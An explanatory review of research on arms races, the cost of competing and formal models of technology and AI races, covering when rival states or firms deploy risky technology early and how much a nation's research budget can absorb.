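Political scientists have spent decades testing whether arms races lead to war. Most compare disputes that followed a build-up by both sides with disputes that did not, and count how many in each group became wars. Miller (2025) reviews this work and adds his own test with newer data. The table shows the results.

| Study | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
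|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller, 2025 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Other researchers found serious faults in Michael Wallace's seemingly overwhelming result. He never published his measure of arms races, and it may have counted cases where only one side was arming. He also split the two world wars into many separate disputes, which made up most of his evidence. When Paul Diehl repeated the analysis with his own measure, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

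Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by rerunning the tests with different measures of arms races and different sets of disputes. The figures in the table are for disputes involving major powers and use Diehl's measure. A difference that large would arise by chance only about three times in 10,000. Miller studied confrontations between long-standing rivals from the nineteenth century onwards, counting those that killed at least 1,000 people as wars. He found a similar difference, although he warns that his measure of build-ups is unfinished.

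In the two more recent studies, a dispute was about three times as likely to become a war if both sides had been building up their forces. Still, roughly three quarters of the disputes that followed a build-up ended without war. In Miller's data, 180 of the 200 wars had no mutual build-up before them.

The pattern varies with the kind of state and the period. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) found that mutual build-ups made war more likely between two major powers and between two minor ones, but not between a major power and a minor one. The link disappeared among major powers after the Second World War. The theory would predict this if nuclear weapons had made war between them far worse than any peace. But much else changed after 1945, including the alliances and the issues in dispute, so the result cannot show that nuclear weapons were responsible.

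A build-up is also a poor measure of what peace costs. A country that doubles its defence spending from 1 to 2 per cent of output may hardly notice the expense, while one that has spent 15 per cent for twenty years may be desperate to stop, even though it is not building up at all. The defence burden, meaning the share of a country's resources that goes to its forces, is the better measure. Sample (1998), in *Military buildups, war, and realpolitik*, therefore examined defence burdens together with build-ups, territorial disputes, the balance of power and nuclear weapons.

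Even a strong link between heavy burdens and war would not establish why states went to war. A government that expects to be attacked will spend heavily, so the danger of war may cause the burden, rather than the burden causing war. The theory also concerns what leaders expect to spend in future, but the records show only past spending.

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by asking whether arms races cause war directly, cause it indirectly, or merely occur in the same places. Two countries that both claim a province, for example, may arm because of the quarrel and later fight because of it. Sample (2002) found that territorial disputes were much more likely to become wars under almost all conditions, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

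*Military Spending and War*, a 2025 paper that compares many countries over 75 years, finds that increases in military spending have no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run and slightly reduce it in the long run. This does not contradict Sample, because one country can spend more without its rival doing the same, and because Sample looked only at states that already had a dispute. The paper also finds that higher spending greatly increases battlefield deaths if war comes, which supports the objection that arming makes war more destructive as well as making peace more expensive.

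None of these studies separates the three motives for attacking first. Dan Reiter made a start in 1995 by counting how many wars began because one side expected the other to attack very soon. He found only three among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack in 1967. He thought other motives also contributed to all three. He suggested that governments often hold back because striking first would make them look like the aggressor and lose them support at home and abroad.

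Reiter's count shows that strict preemption is rare, even though people often call arms races powder kegs. It does not show how many of the other 64 wars began because one side feared decline or wanted to stop paying for peace.

### How often high cost leads to war

The table compares the main cases. The shares of output are rough, and most cover all defence spending rather than the cost of a single rivalry.

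| Case | Yearly share of output | Does fear of decline or attack explain the choice as well? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | About 4% | Yes, better | Attack |
| Israel, 1967 | High, but only during mobilisation | Yes, better | Attack |
| Attacks on Iran, 2025–26 | Very low for the United States | Yes, better | Attack |
| Japan, 1922 | About 3% for the navy | Yes | Agreement |
| Soviet Union, late 1980s | About 15% or more | Partly | Retreat |
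| United States, 1953 | Nearly 14%, including Korea | It predicts an attack that never came | Continued payment, by cheaper means |

Three of these six cases ended in an attack, but cost was not clearly the main reason for any of the three. Of the two states with the heaviest burdens, one retreated and the other kept paying. Both faced a rival with nuclear weapons, so these cases don't show that a heavy burden makes a state peaceful. They do show that the burden alone is a bad guide to what a government will do. The cost of war, the chance to compete more cheaply and the safety of retreat all seem to have mattered more.

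Six cases cannot show how often each outcome occurs, especially when historians know them well because they were dramatic. Suppose that out of 100 expensive rivalries, 5 lead to an attack, 15 to an agreement and 10 to a retreat, while in the other 70 both states keep paying. If historians write about all of the first 30 but only 7 of the other 70, readers will see 37 cases. About 14 per cent of those will have ended in an attack, compared with 5 per cent of all 100 rivalries.

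Expensive rivalries that stay peaceful are easy to overlook. By most outside estimates, North Korea has spent well over a tenth of its output on its forces for decades, and it has not restarted the war that ended in 1953. The statistical studies also overlook some of these cases, though to a lesser degree, because they include only rivals that got into a dispute and leave out states that armed heavily against each other but never came close to fighting. Expensive rivalries therefore probably lead to war less often than the one in four or five that Sample and Miller found among disputes after a build-up, and they must lead even less often to wars fought mainly to save money.

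The most common outcome is almost certainly that states keep paying, often with some change that makes the competition cheaper. To estimate how common the other outcomes are, a researcher would have to start with every state whose defence spending passed some share of output, such as 10 per cent, and follow each one whether or not anything dramatic happened. The researcher would also need to know what each government expected to pay in later years, and few governments have left a record as frank as Eisenhower's letter.

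## Ending a technology race by deploying early

The rivals in these cases tried to end or reduce the cost of competing by attacking, agreeing on limits, retreating or finding cheaper weapons. A state in a research race can also take the drastic step of using the technology before it understands the dangers. The first atomic test shows that governments will sometimes do this. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. He had made errors, but physicists were still worried when they tested the bomb in 1945. The United States had pressed ahead partly because it feared a German bomb.

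Stafford and colleagues built their model to find out when rivals will take such risks. It leaves out the expense of racing, so it shows how much risk a state will accept from fear of losing alone.

### The choice to wait or deploy

Two states compete for a military or political advantage that goes to whichever first makes a technology work. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and each can see the other's level. In every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level, so a state that starts behind may catch up.

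Each state also decides in every period whether to wait or deploy. If it deploys, it chooses how capable a version to use, up to the limit of its knowledge. A state at level 2 can use the most capable version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. The table shows the state's chances in a single attempt, with figures from one of the paper's examples.

| Choice of a state at level 2 | Wins | Nothing happens | Causes a disaster |
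|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Deploy the weaker version | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Deploy the most capable version | 78% | 5% | 17% |

A state at level 1 has only the weakest version and understands it poorly. In the same example, it would have a 33 per cent chance of winning and a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk of disaster. If both states deploy, the one with the more capable version deploys first, and the other can deploy only if the first attempt fails without causing a disaster.

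The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, where e, between 0 and 1, is the enmity between the two states. If either state causes a disaster, both get −1, so an enmity of 0.3 means that losing is 30 per cent as bad as a disaster. Because e is below 1, the model covers only disasters that each state would find worse than its rival's victory.

Stafford and colleagues look for pairs of strategies in which neither state could do better by changing only its own strategy. When several such pairs exist, they report the one with the lowest chance of disaster, so their figures describe the best case.

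### How a safer technology can raise the risk

Suppose one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, enmity is 0.3, and each state has a 25 per cent chance of learning more in each period. The paper gives the states' behaviour for different levels of risk. The last column of the table, calculated from the same figures, adds the chance that the whole race ends in disaster.

| Disaster risk per attempt at the limit of a state's knowledge | What the states do before either reaches level 3 | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
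|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, but use the weaker version if the laggard catches up | About 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits; if tied, both use the most capable version | About 9% |
| 16% | Both always deploy the most capable version they can | About 17% |

Reducing the risk of each attempt from 22 to 16 per cent makes a disaster more than four times as likely, because both states become willing to use versions they had avoided. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Each state's willingness to deploy also gives the other more reason to do so, since it may lose if it keeps waiting. Below about 17 per cent, further improvements reduce the total risk, because the states are already deploying everything they can. But even at 5 per cent per attempt, the lowest value in this example, the race would end in disaster about 5 per cent of the time,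 slightly more often than at 22 per cent.

When enmity is 0.6, the states accept larger risks, and the total risk peaks at a higher level. Safety research is more likely to help when the rivals are bitter enemies, because they would probably have used the dangerous versions anyway. Lower enmity never increases the total risk in this model.

Stafford and colleagues apply this to autonomous weapons. Major military powers have not deployed fully autonomous weapons because they fear terrible mistakes, and a small improvement in safety might persuade them to do so. Researchers might therefore do better to wait until they can make a large improvement, or to work on a weaker version of the technology. To follow this advice, they would need to know how close governments are to deploying, which is hard to judge from outside.

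### Why capable laggards cut corners

Stafford and colleagues find that a race can be more dangerous when one rival is behind than when the two are level, if the laggard badly wants to avoid losing and has a fair chance of winning with what it already knows.

Suppose a laggard is certain to lose if it waits. Losing costs it e, its level of enmity, and a disaster costs it 1. If it deploys, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. Its expected loss from deploying is 0.2 + 0.5e, so it deploys if enmity is above 0.4. If its chance of winning were only 10 per cent, with the same risk of disaster, it would deploy only if enmity were above about 0.67. When enmity is between these two thresholds, the stronger laggard therefore gambles while the weaker one gives up.

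Catching up makes the laggard more careful because it can then get the same capability more safely. In the paper's example of this, the disaster risk of an attempt falls from 11 to 1 per cent. The leader may also take more risk while its rival is behind, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

The formal result depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that deploying the weakest version settles the race in that period, whether by victory or disaster. If the product is high, the race is safer when the states are level. If it is moderate, the race is safer when one state is behind. If it is no more than twice the disaster risk of a well-understood version, neither state deploys until it has mastered the technology. For example, if that risk is 1 per cent and the chance of settling the race is 12 per cent, both states wait if enmity is about 0.17 or lower.

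Outsiders can therefore lower the risk by helping a capable laggard draw level, but raise it by helping a hopeless one become merely capable. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating such help as a general policy, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. Their two main results also hold with more than two states, and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

There is some evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could move 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves gave a higher immediate payoff but increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

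The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. In further exploratory analysis, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so, and that players who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead. The effect of being behind was fairly weak, and in one version of the analysis it could have been due to chance. The setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a danger to everyone.

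### What a cost of competing would add

Stafford and colleagues left the cost of effort out of their model to concentrate on the decision to deploy. Knowledge grows at a fixed rate however much a state spends, and waiting ten periods costs no more than waiting one.

They suggested that such a cost might lead a state to deploy early, but only if it could turn large resources into progress and had no tolerable alternative to the race. They linked the second condition to enmity, since a state with other ways to protect itself is less desperate to win.

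A simple calculation, which goes beyond their model, shows how the mechanism could work. Suppose a state pays k in each period that it stays in the race. The race ends with probability r in each period, without a disaster, and each side is equally likely to win. The race then lasts 1/r periods on average, so the state's expected loss from waiting is

e/2 + k/r.

If the state deploys now, it wins unless a disaster occurs, with probability d, so its expected loss is d. If it quits, its rival wins and the state loses e. The state will deploy when d is smaller than the expected loss from either of its other options. The table uses an enmity of 0.4 and a one-in-ten chance each period that the race ends.

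| Cost of competing per period (k) | Loss from waiting | Loss from quitting | Highest acceptable disaster risk (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 30% |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 40% |
| 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 40% |

Even if competing cost nothing, the state would accept a 20 per cent risk of disaster because it might lose the race. A cost of 0.01 raises the acceptable risk to 30 per cent. Raising the cost above 0.02 has no further effect because the state would rather quit than accept a larger risk. The cost of competing can therefore at most double the acceptable risk in this calculation, from e/2 to e.

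The length of the race matters as much as its yearly cost. If the race had a 5 per cent chance of ending in each period instead of 10 per cent, a cost of 0.01 would be enough to raise the acceptable risk to 40 per cent.

Both of Stafford and colleagues' conditions matter here. A state that cannot turn extra resources into faster progress has little reason to let k grow. A good alternative reduces the loss from quitting. If another technology could reduce that loss from 0.40 to 0.25, no cost of competing would make the state accept a risk above 25 per cent.

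These costs are measured as a fraction of the harm the disaster would do, so the same economic burden raises the acceptable risk less when the disaster is larger. Suppose the disaster would do a country harm equal to ten years of its output. A cost of 0.01 is then a tenth of a year's output in every period, which is a very heavy burden. If the harm were equal to a hundred years of output and enmity stayed the same, that burden would be a cost of only 0.001, and it would raise the acceptable risk by one percentage point instead of ten. The cost of racing is therefore more likely to matter if leaders expect an accident on the scale of a war than if they expect human extinction.

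The calculation also assumes that the state must either deploy now or wait until the race ends. In practice it could wait briefly for the technology to become safer. Suppose the risk of disaster is 25 per cent now, and one more period of research would reduce it to 15 per cent. If k is 0.01, the expected loss is 0.25 from deploying now and 0.30 from waiting until the race ends, but only about 0.165 from waiting one period and then deploying. That total includes 0.01 for another period of effort, 0.02 for the chance that the race ends first, and 0.135 for the remaining disaster risk. The state would deploy at once only if today's risk was already below 16.5 per cent, or below 18.5 per cent if k was 0.03. A high cost of competing makes a state less patient, but fast progress on safety can still make waiting worthwhile.

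Winning the race may not end the spending either. A winner that had to keep spending to stay ahead or to hold its rival down would save less by deploying early, just as a state that wins a war saves less if it has to occupy the defeated country.

### When each rival expects the other to deploy

The largest omission is the rival's response. Suppose the state expects its rival to deploy in this period, with the same disaster risk d. If the state waits, it suffers the disaster with probability d and otherwise loses the race, so its expected loss is d + (1 − d)e. If it deploys first, its expected loss is only d, which is always smaller. With an enmity of 0.4 and a disaster risk of 50 per cent, the expected loss is 0.70 from waiting and 0.50 from deploying. The state would therefore deploy, although it would not accept a risk above 40 per cent if it expected its rival to wait.

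Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a theory of races to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the mental work people do, on this kind of reasoning. One state deploys first and pays a one-off cost I. The technology is safe with probability π, in which case it is worth V. In the simplest version, the leader takes all of this value. Otherwise both states suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. The payoffs are

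leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I  
follower: −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/π, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

For example, suppose π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 200. Leading is better than following once the technology is worth 12.5, but a state can expect to gain from deploying it only once it is worth 62.5. Between those values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", each state deploys even though it expects to lose by it. If the disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 200, the region extends from 12.5 to 262.5.

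A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to go first. Suppose it believes its own deployment would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. With D at 200, going first reduces the expected cost of disaster by 20, which is more than the cost of deploying, so the state would deploy even if the technology were worth nothing to it. This motive grows with the size of the disaster.

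Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that someone will deploy. If both states might wait, the disaster no longer cancels out of the choice between deploying and waiting, because waiting could avoid it. Tan acknowledges that when states can still choose whether to start a race, a large enough shared danger can make restraint stable. His result applies to a race already under way, when each side assumes the other will press ahead.

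Adding a running cost of competing would not change Tan's comparison, because the race ends for both states as soon as either deploys. Here, a state deploys out of the strict preemptive motive, the fear that its rival is about to deploy. The costly-peace motive matters more when neither side expects the other to deploy soon and both face years of further expense. The two motives can also combine. If one government is known to be struggling with the cost, its rival may expect it to deploy early and decide to go first.

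### What rivals know about each other

States often do not know how far their rivals have got. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies how this uncertainty affects the risks they take. In its model, two states have different research capabilities, and each chooses how much to invest in safety, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety. The winner deploys the technology, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety.

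How much a small lead matters depends on a parameter called decisiveness, *m*. If one state's performance is ahead by *a*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*ma*)). With a lead of 0.1, this is about 55 per cent when *m* is 2, 65 per cent when *m* is 6 and 88 per cent when *m* is 20. Greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins.

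Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which each state knows neither side's capability, only its own, or both. The race is at least as safe when states know neither as when they know only their own, because a state that can't tell whether cutting corners will help has less reason to do it. When states know both, they may learn that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and sacrifice safety to win. In the example the researchers plot, with enmity at 0.9, knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it.

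The danger of a close race is clearest when even the smallest lead guarantees victory. The leader's level of safety is then its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 allows the leader to be completely safe. With a lead of 0.45, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and with a lead of 0.09 it is 90 per cent.

Stafford and colleagues seem to contradict this, finding that bitter rivals may become more careful when the laggard catches up. The results differ because in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, cutting corners can put a state ahead of a rival that is almost level, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model, catching up also gives the laggard a safer way to achieve what it could already do. A close AI race could therefore be safer or more dangerous, depending on whether each laboratory's new knowledge mainly makes its systems safer or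 just keeps it competitive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the race to build intercontinental missiles. In the late 1950s the Soviet leadership exaggerated its progress, and by 1957 the American air force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The Americans responded with a rapid programme of their own. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to their 40. They still had more than 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance of Soviet strength can't explain most of the build-up. Much of the race also involved producing missiles rather than discovering how to make them.

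A state in this model has a fixed capability and chooses only how to divide its effort between speed and safety, not how much to spend. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that such races are usually too short for a state to increase its military budget much. They mention costly peace only as a danger of ordinary arms races. They suggest that later models should let states choose their spending, and note that the best choice may be to stay out of the race.

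### Newer models of AI races

Researchers have produced several more models of AI races since 2025, but most leave out the cost of competing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose between pausing, which saves them no money, and racing, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both consider the catastrophe bad enough, both pause. If they are less worried, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it, much like the capable laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model.

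*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research proceeds at its own fixed speed. It assumes "no direct cost of development". Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, at least one must hold back at some point, and both can agree in practice to keep pace with safety. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

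In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop only once. Each firm continues to profit from what it has already built, so neither needs to end the race to avoid a loss. If one firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may continue until disaster is certain. Adding a development cost to these models would probably make restraint more attractive, because a firm would save money by stopping.

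*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the market. Greater spending can therefore increase the cost of competing without making the technology more dangerous to deploy.

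Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes closer to modelling the cost. Each AI company divides its computing power between research, safety and serving customers, so faster research means fewer services to sell. In his illustrative example, three racing companies take 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 4 per cent chance. But Gan leaves the lost services out of the companies' payoffs; including them would give each company a reason to do less research. Even then, the model would not show whether a company would release a dangerous system early, because the companies choose only how fast to work towards a fixed goal.

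In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan models two countries that can pause development together. Both gain from a lower risk of catastrophe and lower development costs, and they can use these gains to pay for monitoring. A more expensive race therefore makes an agreement more attractive, as the cost of battleships did in 1922. In his example, a pause remains workable for about 19 months. After that, growing computing power would let a cheating country advance too quickly for the other to respond, unless the two countries spent more on monitoring than the pause is worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months.

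Gan's result suggests that a high cost of competing gives rivals a reason to agree to a pause if pausing lets both stop spending and each can check that the other has paused. If a state has to keep spending because its rival might continue in secret, it must go on racing, quit or take the risk of deploying early, and the high cost might lead it to deploy. No model described here lets a state choose among all of these options while deciding how much to spend, so the possibility that Stafford and colleagues raised still lacks a full formal test.

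## How much of a nation's resources research can absorb

A government can nearly always spend more on an arms race by buying more ships or calling up more soldiers. A research budget is harder to expand usefully, because each increase tends to produce less progress than the one before. At some point the money would do more good elsewhere, and a sensible government stops increasing the budget. This usually limits the cost of competing in a research race, which in turn limits the pressure to deploy early.

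### How quickly the returns fall

Suppose a government doubles its spending on a research programme, but prices rise, so it gets only 60 per cent more real research input (skilled work and equipment). If the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of that input, progress is about 26 per cent faster (√1.6 ≈ 1.26). The table shows the effect of repeated doublings on a programme that would take ten years at a cost of 0.4 per cent of national output a year.

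| Yearly spending (share of output) | Speed of progress | Years to finish | Total cost (share of one year's output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.00 | 10.0 | 4% |
| 0.8% | 1.26 | 7.9 | 6% |
| 1.6% | 1.60 | 6.3 | 10% |
| 3.2% | 2.02 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 6.4% | 2.56 | 3.9 | 25% |

To halve the time, the government has to spend eight times as much each year and about four times as much in total. In the earlier calculation about early deployment, a state that kept racing expected to pay k/r in total, where k is the yearly cost and r is the yearly chance that the race ends. Here k grows faster than r as a state races harder, so racing harder makes the race shorter but more expensive.

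Even when returns are falling, a government may spend heavily on research if it values the progress enough. With these figures, raising spending by 1 per cent buys about 0.34 per cent more progress, so a government should stop when its spending reaches about 34 per cent of what the progress is worth to it. If it values the progress at 1 per cent of output a year, it will spend about 0.34 per cent of output. If it thinks national survival is at stake and values the progress at 30 per cent of output, it will spend about 10 per cent. Whether a desperate state could usefully spend that much depends on why the returns fall.

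### Why extra money buys less

Research depends on people who take years to train. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending pays salaries, and that the supply of scientists responds little to pay. When the American government spends more on research, much of the increase therefore goes into higher wages. He found that wages rose significantly, particularly for physicists, aeronautical engineers and others in defence-related fields. Postrel, in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, adds that wages did not rise in this way for mining, civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. This makes a general boom in engineering a less likely explanation.

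Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. A programme that seems to have produced 100 units of research may have produced only 67 to 77. Government projects also make scientists more expensive for private firms, which then do less research, so some of the apparent increase is work that has moved from private firms to government projects.

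Higher wages for researchers strain the government's budget more than they strain the country as a whole. If a physicist earns 25 per cent more for the same work, the extra pay is a transfer from taxpayers to the physicist. The country gives up only the work the physicist would otherwise have done. Coe's idea of a costly peace concerns value that rivals destroy, so a research budget inflated by pay rises overstates the cost in his sense. The full amount may still matter to leaders, who have to find the money. If the race lasts ten or fifteen years, higher pay should also attract more students into the field and ease the shortage.

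A larger programme also duplicates more work. Suppose each team has an independent 30 per cent chance of solving a problem within a year. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 51 per cent with two teams, 76 per cent with four and 94 per cent with eight. The second team adds 21 percentage points, more than the 18 added by the last four together. Duplication can be worth the expense when time is short. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, produced both enriched uranium and plutonium because nobody was sure which production method would work. The duplication caused by secrecy is less useful, because rivals repeat each other's mistakes.

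Some steps also have to wait for others. Engineers, for example, cannot correct a design until they have tested it and found what is wrong. Suppose a ten-year programme contains four years of such steps, and money can shorten only the other six. If the government pays to do that part three times as fast, the whole programme takes six years, and no amount of money can reduce it below four. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, call these delays "serial time bottlenecks" and expect them to slow even a very well-funded national project.

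Finally, an organisation that grows quickly becomes less efficient for a while. Suppose a laboratory with 100 experienced researchers hires 100 newcomers. The experienced staff spend 40 per cent of their time training them, and the newcomers work at 30 per cent of full speed in their first year. The laboratory now does the work of 90 experienced researchers while paying twice as many people. The expansion makes sense only if the race lasts long enough for the newcomers to become productive.

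Governments may still be spending less on research than they usefully could. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, estimate that American government research outside defence has earned returns of 140 to 210 per cent since the Second World War. Returns that high suggest that the government could usefully have spent considerably more.

But the benefits come slowly. *Govt R&D Appropriations Account for About One Quarter of Business-Sector TFP Growth* (2023), a summary by the think tank ITIF of an earlier version of the same study, reports that government research spending peaks eight to ten years after Congress approves an increase. Business productivity shows no significant change in the first seven years and is 0.2 per cent higher after fifteen. A government that expects a rival to win in five years could not wait that long. Productivity across all businesses is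 also a poor guide to a crash programme with one military goal, so the study does not show how much such a programme could absorb.

### The largest research efforts

The atomic bomb and the Moon landings are the usual examples of a government sparing no expense to develop a technology. The table compares them with other American efforts. Its first three rows come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, and the fourth comes from the U.S. government's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2005, Historical Tables*.

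| Effort | Peak share of the federal budget | Peak share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo programme | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research after the 1973 oil crisis | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| All federal research and development | 11.7% (1965) | 2.2% (1964) |
| Defence in the Second World War | About 90% | About 37% |

The cost of Apollo depends on what one counts. NASA put it at $19.4 billion in the money of the time, but The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $28 billion for the whole lunar effort. If Apollo's peak share of national output rose in proportion, it would still be only about 0.6 per cent. Berg and Ho use 0.8 per cent, which covers everything NASA did.

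Even the Manhattan Project was largely a production effort. Roughly four fifths of its money went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made uranium and plutonium. Only about 4 per cent went to the laboratory at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb.

The 1964 peak of 2.2 per cent of output covers all federal research, including weapons, space and medicine, so no single race cost nearly that much. Defence research never took more than 1.3 per cent in any year from 1949 to 2005. *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), from NCSES, the American government's science statistics agency, measures spending differently and puts the 1964 federal peak at 1.86 per cent. It also shows that all American research, public and private, stayed below 3.5 per cent of output from 1953 to 2023. Businesses funded about three quarters of it by 2022, up from less than a third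 in 1964. A government that wanted to concentrate the country's research on one race would now have to redirect or hire away people who work for private firms.

The share of output that the United States devoted to defence during the Second World War was about ninety times the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Most of the money bought ships, aircraft, vehicles and ammunition, or supported the armed forces, which had 12 million people by 1945. Research, including the bomb, probably took less than 1 per cent of output.

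The earlier calculation shows how much this difference matters for early deployment. It assumes an enmity of 0.4, a one-in-ten chance each year that the race ends, and a disaster as bad as losing ten years of output. Spending on the scale of Apollo or the Manhattan Project then raises the acceptable risk of disaster only from 20 to 20.4 per cent. Spending as much as the federal government did on all research in 1964 raises it to 22.2 per cent. At the wartime level of 37 per cent of output, the acceptable risk reaches its maximum of 40 per cent.

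### What made large shifts possible

The Manhattan Project and Apollo both began as responses to a perceived threat. American scientists feared a German bomb, and Congress agreed to fund Apollo only after the Soviet Union put the first person in space in 1961. The Congressional Research Service adds that each project had one clear goal and that the government was the customer.

Energy research in the 1970s lacked these advantages. President Carter called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war", but the threat was mainly economic. Officials had to pursue secure supplies, commercial success and a cleaner environment at once. Funding peaked at a quarter of Apollo's share of economic output and dropped steadily during the 1980s, as oil prices fell. A leader who declares an emergency may therefore get much less money than an emergency would seem to call for.

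Central authority also helped the Manhattan Project absorb resources. The army ran it with a top-priority claim on scarce materials, and the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about it. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check", although they knew almost nothing about the work. The project cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times the first estimate. Few peacetime governments could hide an overrun like that. NASA had to persuade Congress in public to fund Apollo every year, and the program's funding peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing.

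The wartime economy expanded so quickly partly because it had spare capacity. About one American worker in seven was still unemployed in 1940, and many factories could have produced more. Much of industry could also switch products. Car companies began making tanks, aircraft engines and bombers, and their workers could learn the new jobs in weeks or months. Training them as nuclear physicists would have taken far longer. Spare factories and workers therefore help a research race mainly when it needs large plants, as the Manhattan Project did.

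The public had to accept the sacrifice as well. Americans put up with rationing and a much broader income tax because the country was at war, and most expected the hardship to end when the war did. In a peacetime research race, a government cannot say when the effort will end or whether it will succeed. It would probably have trouble getting the same consent, even with the same factories and legal powers.

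### Whether research has ever made a race unsustainable

Stafford and colleagues could not easily name a race that became unsustainable because of research spending. The American figures support this view. The United States kept federal research spending at around 2 per cent of output for several years in the 1960s without serious economic difficulty, then let it fall as priorities changed.

Britain comes closer to a counterexample. In 1960 it cancelled Blue Streak, a ballistic missile still in development, after the expected cost had risen far above early estimates. The government also doubted that the missile would survive a surprise attack, and it arranged to buy American missiles instead. A research programme had become too expensive for a fairly rich country, but much of the expected cost was for building and deploying the missiles, and Britain had an ally that would sell it a substitute.

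The hardest case is the Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", the American missile defence research programme that President Reagan announced in 1983. Many people credit SDI with drawing the Soviet Union into a technological race it could not afford. If research spending ever ruined a competitor, the Soviet Union is a likely example, because its economy was growing slowly and defence already took about 15 per cent of output. The Reagan administration planned to spend only about $3.8 billion on SDI in 1986, less than 0.1 per cent of American output.

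The CIA's then-secret *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987) estimated what it might cost the Soviet Union to respond to SDI. A limited response, with more missiles, bombers and anti-satellite weapons, would cost less than 35 billion rubles and have only a modest effect on the economy. A response that relied on advanced technology could cost well above 100 billion rubles over ten years.

The analysts then worked out how much the Soviet Union could spare in the 1990s if its economy grew by 2.5 per cent a year and defence kept its 15 per cent share of the economy. The government would have about 185 billion rubles for a response if it froze all other military spending, but only about 40 billion if that spending grew by 2 per cent a year. It could therefore pay for the limited response fairly easily, but the advanced one would mean cutting other forces or giving defence a larger share.

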